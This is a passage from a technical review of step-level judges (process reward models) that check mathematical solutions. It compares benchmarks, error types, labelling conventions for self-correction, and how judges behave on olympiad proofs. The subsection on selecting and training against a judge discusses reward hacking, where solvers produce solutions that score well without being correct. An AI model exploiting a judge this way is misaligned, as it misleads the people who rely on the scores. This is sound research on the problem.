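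Comparing the trained judge with the general-purpose models gives a rough check on whether a shortage of step labels caused the weakness. If it did, the judge should fall furthest behind those models on the three supposedly rare patterns. It trails o3-mini by 5, 8 and 8 points on those patterns (about 7 on average) and by 9, 8 and 2 points on the other three (about 6 on average). The three supposedly rare patterns are also the weakest for all five prompted models.

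This doesn't rule out rarity. OpenAI hasn't published o3-mini's training data, which may include step labels, and the patterns could also be rare in ordinary mathematical text. But a claim about rarity in ordinary text would be different from the one about step labels, and harder to test.

The position of the first error may also explain the low accuracy on the three weak patterns. In those patterns the first error comes by about step 3, and in the others it comes after step 5. A judge that reads only the solution so far has less to compare an early step with. The Qwen judge and o3-mini both tend to report the first error later than it occurs, while Math-Shepherd's judge often reports an error too early. *TIM-PRM* (2025), which examines judges for problems with images, describes a similar fault and suggests that rollout labels cause it. On a hard problem, few continuations succeed even from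 a valid first step, so these labels train the judge to score opening steps low.

An early error also makes more of the solution's steps wrong, which directly affects the score. About half the steps are wrong in the transformation set, compared with a quarter in the integration set. If the Qwen judge matched its overall accuracy on correct steps and its overall accuracy on wrong steps in both sets, it would score 65 on the transformation set and 68 on the integration set. The difference in the share of wrong steps therefore explains 3 of the 19 points between its actual scores on the two sets.

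Six patterns are too few to tell these explanations apart. There are only 20 ways to choose three of the six, and selecting for early position gives the same three as selecting for supposed rarity.

### Eight kinds of error

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) sort test cases by the kind of error instead. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce a specified flaw. People checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories, eight with errors and one with alternative correct solutions to the same problem.

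The overall score is again the average of the two F1 measures. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 65.5, its 72-billion-parameter version 68.2, and the best general-purpose models 68.8. People scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases. The share of wrong steps caught is easier to interpret than these scores:

| Kind of error | Average position of first error | Caught by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Caught by GPT-4o |
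|---|---|---|---|
| Needless steps | 7.8 | 3.5% | 70.4% |
| Circular reasoning | 4.9 | 16.3% | 66.2% |
| Missing condition or premise | 6.2 | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Subtly altered statement | 8.3 | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Contradiction between steps | 9.1 | 37.6% | 74.3% |
| Rule used where it doesn't apply | 6.8 | 39.1% | 80.4% |
| False statement | 8.0 | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| False statement made with great confidence | 11.4 | 60.5% | 56.5% |

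GPT-4o leads partly because it rejects more steps in general. On the solutions with needless steps, it also rejected a third of the steps that were fine.

The missing-conditions category is the closest to the unstated conditions that make case splits and substitutions hard to check. OpenAI's o1-mini caught 33% of these errors, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 caught 28%. Both models and GPT-4o had their lowest catch rates in this category. People scored 81.6 on it, close to their overall score, so a careful reader can see these flaws.

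GPT-4o, however, caught twice as many misapplied rules as the trained judge did. Misapplying a rule resembles using a true lemma in the wrong setting, so a general-purpose model may be the better choice for checking that kind of step. The two models differ in size, training and strictness, so the result doesn't show that the trained judge lacked labels for misapplied rules.

The alternative solutions category tests whether a judge rejects correct steps. The Qwen judge scores 99.7, which suggests that it does not reject every unfamiliar method. However, the category contains no wrong steps, so a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score. Math-Shepherd's judge, which rejects steps more readily, scores 86.1.

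### What the errors have in common

The PRMBench results partly support the position explanation. Leaving aside needless steps, the Qwen judge catches the fewest errors in the two categories where the first error comes earliest, and the most in the category where it comes latest. GPT-4o shows no such trend. Song and colleagues also looked directly at position and found that trained judges did better on later errors, while the commercial models did about equally well on early and late ones. Position may therefore contribute to the trained judges' weakness on Socratic-PRMBench, but it explains less convincingly why the general-purpose models are weak on the same patterns.

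These comparisons still don't separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of its kind. A better test would insert the same error early in one copy of a solution and late in another.

Accuracy also seems to depend on how much of a solution a judge has to consider. *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, reports how often 23 models located 24 kinds of corruption. The models did worst when steps were reordered, locating the error 28.7% of the time on average. They did best on flaws that a reader can detect within a single step, such as an incorrect extrapolation, at 57.8%. Reordering adds no unfamiliar steps, so the difficulty is in checking how the steps depend on one another.

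Errors on redundant steps suggest another cause, the labelling standard. Song and colleagues say that PRM800K's neutral label often covers redundant steps. A judge may therefore have trained on many such steps without learning to reject them. The Qwen judge's PRMBench score in this category is 49, and a judge that accepted every step would get about 46. The Qwen judge's score therefore reflects near-total acceptance rather than guessing.

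One comparison suggests that labels for a particular flaw help a judge catch it. ReasonEval-7B, which gives each step a separate score for redundancy, caught 25.1% of needless steps, while the Qwen judge caught 3.5%. ReasonEval-7B caught fewer wrong steps than the Qwen judge in each of the other seven error categories, so something about its training or scoring evidently helps with redundancy. But redundancy is a fault of style, and what counts as too much is partly a convention. Labels could matter less for a missing case, where the step's validity is a matter of logic.

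### Adding error types to the training

Pala and colleagues tested whether a judge improves when it is trained to identify the type of error. Their judge, PathFinder-PRM, processes each step in two passes. The first pass predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a misapplied formula, and whether it conflicts with the question or an earlier step. The second pass takes those two predictions as input and scores the step. The training set of about 400,000 samples comes mostly from PRM800K, and another language model supplied the missing error types.

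The team also trained one version that makes a single decision about errors before scoring and another that scores directly. The last column shows average accuracy on six sets of problems when each judge chose which steps a solver should continue from.

| Training | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then a score | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3% |
| Error or no error, then a score | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4% |
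| Score only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5% |

Naming the error types barely changed the PRMBench result but improved the ProcessBench result by 2.5 points. The gain in guided solving looks larger, but almost all of it comes from two small sets, AIME (30 problems) and AMC (40 problems), where the full version solved six more problems than the version with a single error decision. On the other four sets, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. No version left an error type out of its training data, so the experiment doesn't test performance on unseen types.

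The medical benchmark *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It defines 14 types of clinical error, and 86 physicians reviewed solutions containing them. The researchers then trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on similar material. It scored 86.6 on the benchmark, compared with 75.4 for GPT-5.4, the best of 20 prompted models. The trained judge did worst on two types of error. It missed nearly half of the skipped prerequisites and about a third of the omitted safety checks, such as overlooking a patient's allergy.

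The team also found that training examples containing those two errors raised the share the judge caught by 7.4 points for skipped prerequisites and 20.2 points for missed safety checks. Taken with the overall miss rates, these gains suggest that a judge trained without the examples would still catch a little under half of each. This is the closest any of these breakdowns comes to a deletion test. It suggests that labels for a specific error help, sometimes a lot, but that a judge can catch some of those errors without them.

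This experiment varies a type of error, whereas the deletion test proposed for mathematics varies a whole move. The other clinical error types stay in the training data, and some are closely related to the one being varied. For example, learning to flag an incomplete list of possible diagnoses may help a judge detect a skipped prerequisite.

Listing types of error in the prompt can help a judge identify flawed solutions without any new labels. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, asked general-purpose models whether solutions to 204 competition problems were sound, then repeated the test with a prompt that listed types of error to look for, including circular reasoning and guessing from examples. The F1 score for identifying flawed solutions rose from 52.9 to 66.7 for the open model QwQ-32B and from 75.9 to 82.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models may already have been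 able to recognise these errors but not checked for them under the first prompt.

However, a list of possible errors may just make a model reject more solutions, and that alone can raise this F1 score. One part of the test has 56 solutions, of which 26 are flawed, so a judge that rejected all 56 would score 63.4. QwQ-32B rose from 37.8 to 50.0 on this part, which is still below that score. Gemini rose from 62.8 to 73.3, which is better evidence that it can tell flawed solutions from correct ones.

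### Leaning towards acceptance or rejection

The same ambiguity affects both step benchmarks. Most judges lean towards accepting steps, some lean the other way, and the lean can change from one benchmark to another:

| Judge | Socratic-PRMBench: correct steps accepted | Socratic-PRMBench: wrong steps caught | PRMBench: correct steps accepted | PRMBench: wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% | 95.4% | 30.6% |
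| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% | 88.5% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.5% | 82.9% | 58.2% |

Skywork-PRM-7B appears to reject almost every step on Socratic-PRMBench and to accept most steps on PRMBench. But the PRMBench paper also reports a second set of figures for this judge, in which it accepts only 30.1% of correct steps and catches 79.7% of wrong ones. The judge's overall score is 65.1 in the first set and 36.2 in the second. A difference this large on the same benchmark probably comes from how the team ran the judge or set its cut-off, so Skywork's apparent strictness is weak evidence about what it learned.

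The Qwen judge and ReasonEval-7B are more consistently lenient, which suggests that errors on unseen moves tend to be false acceptances. A cut-off could still explain part of this leniency. AUROC, which uses no cut-off, would help to settle this, but neither benchmark reports it by category. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logic and science, at least separately counts how often a judge objects before the first error and how often it misses that error, for each error type.

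Training can also change the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for reducing false acceptances. On PRMBench, the method reduced them significantly and increased false rejections only slightly. The paper argues that false rejections matter less because they don't directly harm the solver that learns from the judge. That may be true if they are scattered at random, but not if they are concentrated on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, and an average over all steps can't distinguish the two cases.

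### Counting moves in the training data

A breakdown by category can show that judges miss incomplete plans or missing conditions, but not that unfamiliarity is the reason. The categories also differ in where the error occurs, the share of steps that are wrong, how much of the solution a judge must consider, and whether the flaw is labeled as an error. Testing whether rarity explains the misses would require counting how often each category appears in the judges' training data.

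The count should cover the data each judge was trained on and record correct and wrong examples of each move separately. If a training set contained thousands of valid case splits and almost no incomplete ones, a judge could learn from it that case splits are always valid.

Counts for a single judge would still leave the other explanations open, so the comparison needs at least two judges with different training data. Suppose judge A trained on many examples of move $m$ and judge B on few, while both trained on similar numbers of move $n$. If $s$ stands for a judge's score on a move, the relevant quantity is

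$$(s_{A,m} - s_{B,m}) - (s_{A,n} - s_{B,n}).$$

Both judges take the same test, so any difference in difficulty between $m$ and $n$ that affects them equally cancels out. A clearly positive result would suggest that familiarity helps. The judges should also start from the same base model, since one base model may already be better at $m$ than another.

The published scores are enough to calculate this quantity but not to interpret it. On Socratic-PRMBench, the Qwen judge beats Math-Shepherd's by about 5 points on deduction but trails it by about half a point on decomposition, a difference of about −6. Decompositions may make up a smaller share of the Qwen judge's training data, but it is equally possible that the two judges' base models, labels or cut-offs cause the difference. We can't tell without a count of the decompositions in each judge's training data.

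Rare moves make counting difficult. If a move occurs once in 1,000 steps, a researcher needs about 100,000 steps to find 100 examples, so a program would have to sort them. A program that wrongly assigns 1% of other steps to that move would produce about ten false examples for every real one, so people would have to check the steps it picks out.

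## Self-correction and unfamiliar solution styles

Counting how often a rare move appears in a judge's training data takes a lot of work, but self-correction should be almost absent from older data because of how that data was produced. Older solvers rarely noticed their own mistakes, and the usual way of labelling steps left out whatever came after a mistake. OpenAI's o1 and similar models then began writing long solutions in which they make an error, catch it and go back. Judges trained on the older labels now had to assess a common move that those labels hardly covered. This is an imperfect natural experiment, because the new solutions are also longer and come from stronger solvers.

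### The first-error convention

Step datasets typically include every step of a correct solution but only the steps up to the first error in a flawed one, so they have no labels for sound recoveries after that error. This is true of most of PRM800K. A dataset that keeps the later steps but marks them all as wrong, as LeanPRM does, mislabels sound recoveries.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for stopping at the first error, which is that later steps build on the error and their correctness becomes ill-defined. Suppose a solver working on the quartic sets $y = x + \frac{1}{x}$ but writes $x^2 + \frac{1}{x^2} = y^2$, forgetting to subtract 2. It gets $y^2 - 4y + 5 = 0$ and concludes that there are no real roots. The conclusion follows from the equation, but the equation is wrong, so a labeller could reasonably mark that step correct or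 incorrect. Stopping at the first error avoids this ambiguity, and it lost little information while solvers seldom recovered from their errors.

A self-correcting solver might notice the missing 2, replace the equation with $y^2 - 4y + 3 = 0$ and finish correctly. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, propose two rules for labelling such a solution. Under "error propagation", a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Here "no real roots" is wrong under the first rule, and the repaired equation is correct under the second.

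When a solver corrects its own mistake, the judge must check that the correction is right, which may be a matter of ordinary algebra. The judge must also check that the rest of the solution no longer uses whatever the solver retracted, which can mean comparing lines that are far apart.

### Judges on solutions with corrected errors

Yang and colleagues tested how well older judges handle self-correction, using two sets of solutions that all reach the right final answer. In one set every step is correct, and in the other each solution contains an error that the solver later corrects. The table shows how often three public judges accepted the solutions as correct.

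| Judge | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

The judges' apparent failure on a move they hadn't seen in training may only reflect a different definition of a correct solution. A judge trained to find the first error should object to the wrong step even if the solver corrects it later. If the verdict on a solution depends on its lowest step score, a perfect step judge would reject everything in the second set and get 0%. The Qwen judge's 88% would then be a bad result, because the judge would usually have missed the error. If the verdict depends on the last step's score, a perfect judge would get 100%. Yang and colleagues don't specify which rule they used for this test, though they use the last step's score when selecting among solutions.

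They also tested judges step by step on 800 long solutions, which o1 and people had labelled under the two new rules. They trained their own judge on about 1.7 million labelled samples that include the steps after an error.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Accepted steps that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by the team on PRM800K | 96% | 64% |
| Trained by the team on Math-Shepherd's data | 99% | 61% |
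| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 63% |
| Math-Shepherd's own judge | 38% | 86% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35% | 94% |
| New judge | 81% | 85% |

The two judges that lost the most on corrected errors also reject nearly two-thirds of all correct steps in these solutions, so their trouble may have more to do with long solutions in general than with self-correction. The judges in the second and fourth rows were both trained on Math-Shepherd's data, yet one accepts almost every correct step and the other rejects most of them. Missing labels alone can't explain opposite errors, so the base model or the cut-off must matter a good deal.

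The new judge's F1 for correct steps, the harmonic mean of the two columns, is 0.828, and the best older judge's is 0.768. The older judge's score may be little better than it would get by accepting every step. The second row's figures are possible only if at most about 61% of the steps in the test are correct, and at that share a judge that accepted every step would score 0.76. The new judge is clearly more useful than that, but it had an advantage because its training solutions came from the same solver as the test solutions and were labeled by the same rules.

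A test with another solver gives some independent support. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 supplied ten solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, with at most two correct per problem. The new judge picked a correct solution for 16 problems, compared with 11 for the best older judge.

### Removing the steps after an error

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of their judge without the labels for anything after the first error. One used the same solutions, so it had fewer labels. Another used extra solutions to bring the number of labels back up. The table shows how often each judge selected a solution with the right answer.

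| Training labels | MATH, best of 8 | MATH, best of 64 | AIME, best of 8 | AIME, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 78.6% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 76.4% | 78.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, same number of labels | 77.0% | 79.2% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

This comes close to the deletion test, because the labels leave out one group of steps and the amount of data is matched. The loss is small. On MATH, the matched judge ties with the full judge at 64 solutions and is slightly ahead at 16 and 32. On AIME, it is behind by one or two problems out of 30.

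Two things keep it from being the deletion test. The cut removes every step after an error, including those that build on the error, while leaving in place the moments where a solver doubts a correct step and confirms it. So the truncated judges still trained on much of the language of self-correction. The measure is also the selected answer, and a judge can select well without recognising a single recovery. Scoring the truncated judges on the 800 labelled solutions would have been much more informative, particularly on the recoveries alone. (Socratic-PRMBench's verification category doesn't fill this gap, since it tests whether judges notice faulty checks, not whether they accept sound ones.)

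The new judge's lead over older judges grows with the amount of self-correction. It averages 0.4 points on grade-school problems, where solutions contain an average of 2.5 words like "reconsider", and 8 points on AIME, where they contain 12. However, AIME solutions are also longer, averaging 26 steps rather than 7, and the problems are much harder, so self-correction may not be the cause.

### Relabelling and rewriting

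Self-correction also adds errors to rollout labels, because a wrong step can get a positive label when a continuation corrects it. To reduce these errors, Xie and colleagues have a second model read each successful continuation. They don't count a continuation in a step's favour if it succeeded by explicitly correcting that step.

This raised the labels' F1 against PRM800K's human labels from 0.52 to 0.69 when a general-purpose model wrote the continuations. The gain was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.73, with the mathematics model used for the training data. Even so, the trained judge's average ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

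Three further rounds of training brought it to 57.4. In each round, the judge's score replaced any label that differed from it by more than a set amount. This works when strong disagreement usually means that the label is wrong. But if the judge is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar move, it could overwrite correct labels with its own mistake.

ProcessBench can't show whether a judge recognises when a solution corrects its own mistakes. *OPV* (Wu, Kong et al., 2025) points out that the benchmark's solutions come from models that don't reason at length, and that most recent reasoning judges now score above 90 at detecting whether those solutions contain an error. *OPV*'s method removes the self-corrections before judging. A language model condenses the long solution into a linear one, dropping abandoned attempts and recalculations, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge then looks for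 the first error in what remains. The team trained this judge on about 40,000 expert-labelled solutions. On a held-out set of 2,200, it detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 83.1, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview and 75.5 for the model the team started from.

This approach rewrites an unfamiliar kind of solution as a familiar one, so the result depends on the rewriting. The judge screened a public set of solutions, using the solvers' own summaries to save money. People checked 50 of the solutions it flagged and agreed with 44 of the verdicts. In two of the other six, the solution was sound but its summary had introduced a gap. A summary can also hide a gap in the original solution. The team's rewriting prompt tells the model to produce a solution with no logical gaps and to add nothing new, but a model might fill a gap anyway. Checking only the flagged solutions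 can't detect this.

Wu and colleagues also prompt their judge to count a step as correct if a later revision properly fixes it, so at least three definitions of a correct step are in use. For the quartic with the forgotten 2, the first-error convention marks the mistake as wrong and either ignores the repair or marks it wrong too. Yang and colleagues mark the mistake as wrong and the repair as correct. Under Wu and colleagues' prompt, both would count as correct. Part of any judge's apparent failure on self-correction may therefore come from training under one definition and testing under another.

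Jia and colleagues suggest an untested way to reconcile these definitions. They would represent a solution as a graph of the claims currently in force, with arrows showing which claims follow from which. A correction deletes the retracted claims, so repairing the quartic's equation would also remove the claim "no real roots". A judge trained on ordinary linear solutions could then score the graph before and after each step, and a fall in the estimated chance of error would mean the step had helped. Working out everything a correction retracts is hard, since a solver usually names only the mistake.

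### Solvers with other styles

Solvers also differ in how they approach a problem. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, give the example of finding the largest of five numbers given the sums of all ten pairs. GPT-4o analyses the sums and calculates, a large Qwen model sets up equations, and a very small one tries out possibilities. A judge trained on one solver's steps may therefore do worse on another's. The team distinguishes this distribution shift in the steps from a shift in the problems, as when a judge trained on school mathematics assesses olympiad solutions.

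Their remedy is to show the judge labelled examples. A program first finds the most similar problems in a database and adds them, with their solutions, to the judge's input. It then searches the solutions to similar problems for steps resembling the one under review. It looks for similar problems first because steps that look alike can mean different things in different problems. For example, $p$ may be a prime in one problem and a probability in another. The table shows ProcessBench F1 with and without each kind of example.

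| Examples shown | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Similar problems | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Once the judge has similar problems, adding similar steps improves its score by only 0.8 points on average, and nearly all of that comes from Omni-MATH, one of the two olympiad-level sets. If unfamiliar steps were the main difficulty, similar steps would probably help more. The largest gain comes from showing similar problems for grade-school questions, and may have little to do with style. The ablation has no version with randomly chosen examples, so some of the gain could come from having any worked examples at all.

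The results also don't compare the judge's accuracy on different solvers, so they don't measure the step-level shift directly. The method has a more basic limit when a solution uses a new kind of reasoning step, because the database would contain no labelled example to retrieve. It also fits recoveries badly, because the judge's input format assumes that all the earlier steps are correct, while a recovery corrects a mistake in one of them.

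### Selecting and training against a judge

Using a judge can change which solutions it has to assess, as the theory of adaptive use predicts. Best-of-N selection is the mildest case, since the solver stays the same and a larger N only gives an overrated wrong solution more chances to be selected.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, measured this with a judge trained on a weaker solver's solutions. They compared hard and soft rollout labels with a compromise between the two. If a share $p$ of a step's continuations succeed, the compromise label is

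$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right).$$

A value of $\eta$ near zero gives the soft label $p$, and a very large one gives the hard label. At $\eta = 10$, the setting in this experiment, one success in 16 earns a label of 0.72, compared with 0.06 under soft labelling and 1 under hard labelling. The stronger solver got 66.2% of MATH problems right without a judge. With one, its accuracy was as follows:

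| Solutions to choose from | Compromise labels | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

All three judges helped a solver stronger than the one they had learned from, but the gains stalled after 16 solutions, and with soft and hard labels they shrank by about a point. The team calls this reward hacking, meaning that the selected solutions score well without being right. A similar problem appeared with the solver that had supplied the training data, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole cause. The judge's size also seems to matter. With another solver, a 1-billion-parameter judge stopped improving after 16 solutions, while a 3-billion-parameter judge kept improving up to 64.

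The team attributes the weaker gains on strong solvers to rollout labels, which are low when the model writing the continuations is too weak to finish from a correct step. A judge trained on these labels may therefore learn to reject precisely the unfamiliar moves that make a stronger solver better.

More recent results show that the harm from choosing among more solutions depends on the judge. Jia and colleagues had six judges choose among 8, 32 and 64 solutions to MATH problems. With a weak Mistral solver, accuracy under ImplicitPRM fell from 19.0% to 17.6% as the number of solutions grew from 8 to 64. ImplicitPRM computes its scores from the text probabilities of two language models. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 22.8% when taking the most common answer, and from 25.0% to 35.4% with the team's own judge. With a stronger Qwen solver, no judge's accuracy rose by more than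 a point between 32 and 64 solutions.

How people use the scores also matters. On the 2025 AIME, Wu and colleagues found that picking the solution their judge rated highest lost its advantage over majority voting as the number of solutions grew. Using the judge's ratings to weight the votes kept the advantage, reaching 73.3% with 64 solutions from one solver, about 7 points above an unweighted vote. With weighted voting, a wrong answer usually needs support from several solutions to win, rather than from a single overrated one.

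Training a solver on a judge's scores puts more pressure on the judge than using the scores to select solutions, but a small amount of training can still help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had two solvers write 16 solutions to each problem, then fine-tuned them on the solutions their judge scored highest. Accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 32.5% for one solver and from 42.8% to 44.7% for the other. These solvers only learned to imitate their own best-rated work, whereas longer reinforcement learning can move a solver much further from the solutions the judge was trained on. Jia and colleagues describe reward hacking as an open problem in reinforcement learning of this kind. Measuring it for kinds of moves the judge was not trained on would require new step labels for each kind at several points in training, because a solver's final answers can keep improving while the judge accepts more and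 more of its wrong steps.

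## Harder problems, open-ended proofs and other subjects

A judge can also meet new moves when the problems change. Olympiad problems, full proofs and questions about law or biology all require steps that are rare in school algebra. Studies of a judge's results on this material give less direct evidence about unseen moves than the deletion test does, because they removed nothing from the training labels and the new material differs from the old in many ways besides its moves.

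### ProcessBench by difficulty

Zheng and colleagues reported in ProcessBench (December 2024) that judges trained on grade-school and MATH problems did much worse on olympiad problems. The table shows F1 on the four subsets, from easiest to hardest. The first three judges are scoring judges, and the last two are general-purpose models prompted to find the first error.

| Judge | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
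|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Skywork-PRM-7B beat the judge trained on PRM800K at grade-school level but scored less than half as much as that judge on the olympiad sets. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the known weaknesses of rollout labels are the cause. Those weaknesses can't fully explain the drop on harder problems, because GPT-4o also lost 26 points between the easiest and hardest subsets, and the PRM800K judge lost 24.

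A Qwen3-4B that was not trained as a judge but reasons before answering averages 74.3 across the four subsets, well above the 56.5 of the best of the scoring judges in the 2024 study. The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prompted in 2026 average between 79.8 and 84.9. Oddly, o1-mini had already averaged 87.9 in 2024. The two teams used different prompts, and at scores this high, mistakes in the benchmark's labels may matter too.

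Scores also drop less on harder problems than they used to. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. The model's F1 fell only from 69.7 on grade-school problems to 62.1 on Omni-MATH.

The two accuracies behind F1 change differently from judge to judge as problems get harder. The PRM800K judge located the error in 53% of flawed grade-school solutions but only 30% of flawed Omni-MATH ones, while its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 95% to 86%. Qwen3-8B located errors about equally often on both subsets (55% and 54%), but its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 96% to 73%. Skywork-PRM-7B got worse at both locating errors and accepting correct solutions.

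Longer solutions explain part of this, since every extra correct step is another chance for a false rejection. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on the grade-school subset and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. If Skywork-PRM-7B made mistakes independently at each step, at its grade-school rate, it would accept about 73% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, down from 83% on the grade-school subset. It accepted 32%. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives 94% on OlympiadBench, but it accepted 76%.

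The labels are also less certain on hard problems. The first three annotators agreed on 96% of the correct grade-school solutions but only 80% of the correct Omni-MATH ones. The team added annotators until three agreed, but some of the judges' apparent mistakes on olympiad problems may still be labeling errors.

### Ranking failures and cut-off failures

A scoring judge's F1 can fall sharply on new material even if the judge still ranks steps perfectly. Suppose it scores three correct steps in school problems at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two wrong steps at 0.4 and 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them. If every score is 0.25 lower on olympiad problems, the correct steps still outrank the wrong ones and AUROC stays at 1, but the third correct step scores 0.45 and the judge rejects it. If the judge rejects a third of all correct steps this way, a correct nine-step solution has only about a 3%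 chance of passing. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would separate the correct steps from the wrong ones again.

A modest number of labelled steps from the new material can fix a cut-off failure, while fixing a ranking failure usually requires retraining. A cut-off failure may not affect best-of-N selection at all, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the solutions.

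Kamoi and colleagues report that the AUROC of FoVer's Qwen judge stays between 84 and 88 on all four ProcessBench subsets, which suggests that the judge can still rank steps on harder problems. The untrained Qwen model's AUROC was nearly flat too, so FoVer's training didn't produce the flatness. AUROC is also more forgiving than F1, because it compares individual steps and leaves out everything after the first error, whereas F1 gives credit only if the judge gets the whole solution right. A judge with the same accuracy per step on every subset would have a flat AUROC and a falling F1, because harder problems have longer solutions.

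Zheng and colleagues tested the cut-off explanation on the Skywork judges by choosing the best cut-off for each subset separately. For Skywork-PRM-7B, this raised F1 from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH, still far below its 70.8 on grade-school problems. A uniform shift in scores therefore accounts for very little of the drop. Scores may still shift by different amounts from problem to problem, which one cut-off per subset can't correct.

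### Hard2Verify

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer. To build Hard2Verify, which focuses on proofs, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. The benchmark contains 200 of these solutions, over three-quarters of them to open-ended problems. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong.

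The labelling rules cover lemmas and case splits. A step that cites a theorem is correct only if the theorem's assumptions hold and the solver applies its conclusion properly. "Case 2 is similar" passes only if the annotator confirms that the same argument works. Any step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, even if its own logic is sound. The guidelines also note that a proof that never mentions one of its cases is awkward to label, because there is no concrete step to mark.

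The table shows how some of the 29 judges did on single steps. The last four are scoring judges, and the others write out an analysis.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% | 65.3% |
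| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 28.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6% | 25.5% | 38.5% |

Most of the weaker judges accept nearly everything. At locating the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 here. Writing an analysis isn't enough to prevent this, since GPT-4.1 writes one and catches only one wrong step in seven. The models that catch the most errors reason at length and are good at solving such problems themselves.

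Skywork-PRM-7B is the exception. Its balanced accuracy is below 50%, which means it accepts a larger share of wrong steps than of correct ones. A badly placed cut-off can't explain this. If a judge ranks steps well, a shift in its scores can lower its balanced accuracy only to 50%, by making it accept or reject everything.

gpt-oss-20B judges proof steps more accurately when it reasons for longer. The harmonic mean of its two step-level accuracies rises from 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort. Taking the majority verdict of up to 16 quick attempts gave no meaningful improvement. So the quick attempts tend to miss the same errors, and the model can find at least some of them when it works through the proof more carefully.

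A careless check can miss an invalid conclusion drawn from a correct calculation. On a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equation held for one input, then matched coefficients as if it held for every input. Two different polynomials can agree at a single point, as $x^2$ and $x$ do at $x = 1$, so their coefficients need not match. An open ByteDance model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

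### Commercial models as judges

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave four commercial models the same instructions as their own small judges. Besides Hard2Verify, they used IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 proofs for each of its 30 problems. Human graders sorted these proofs into four grades, but the team separated only fully correct proofs from the rest. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns show balanced accuracy on whole solutions. The LeanPRM-Bench column shows the share of proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly.

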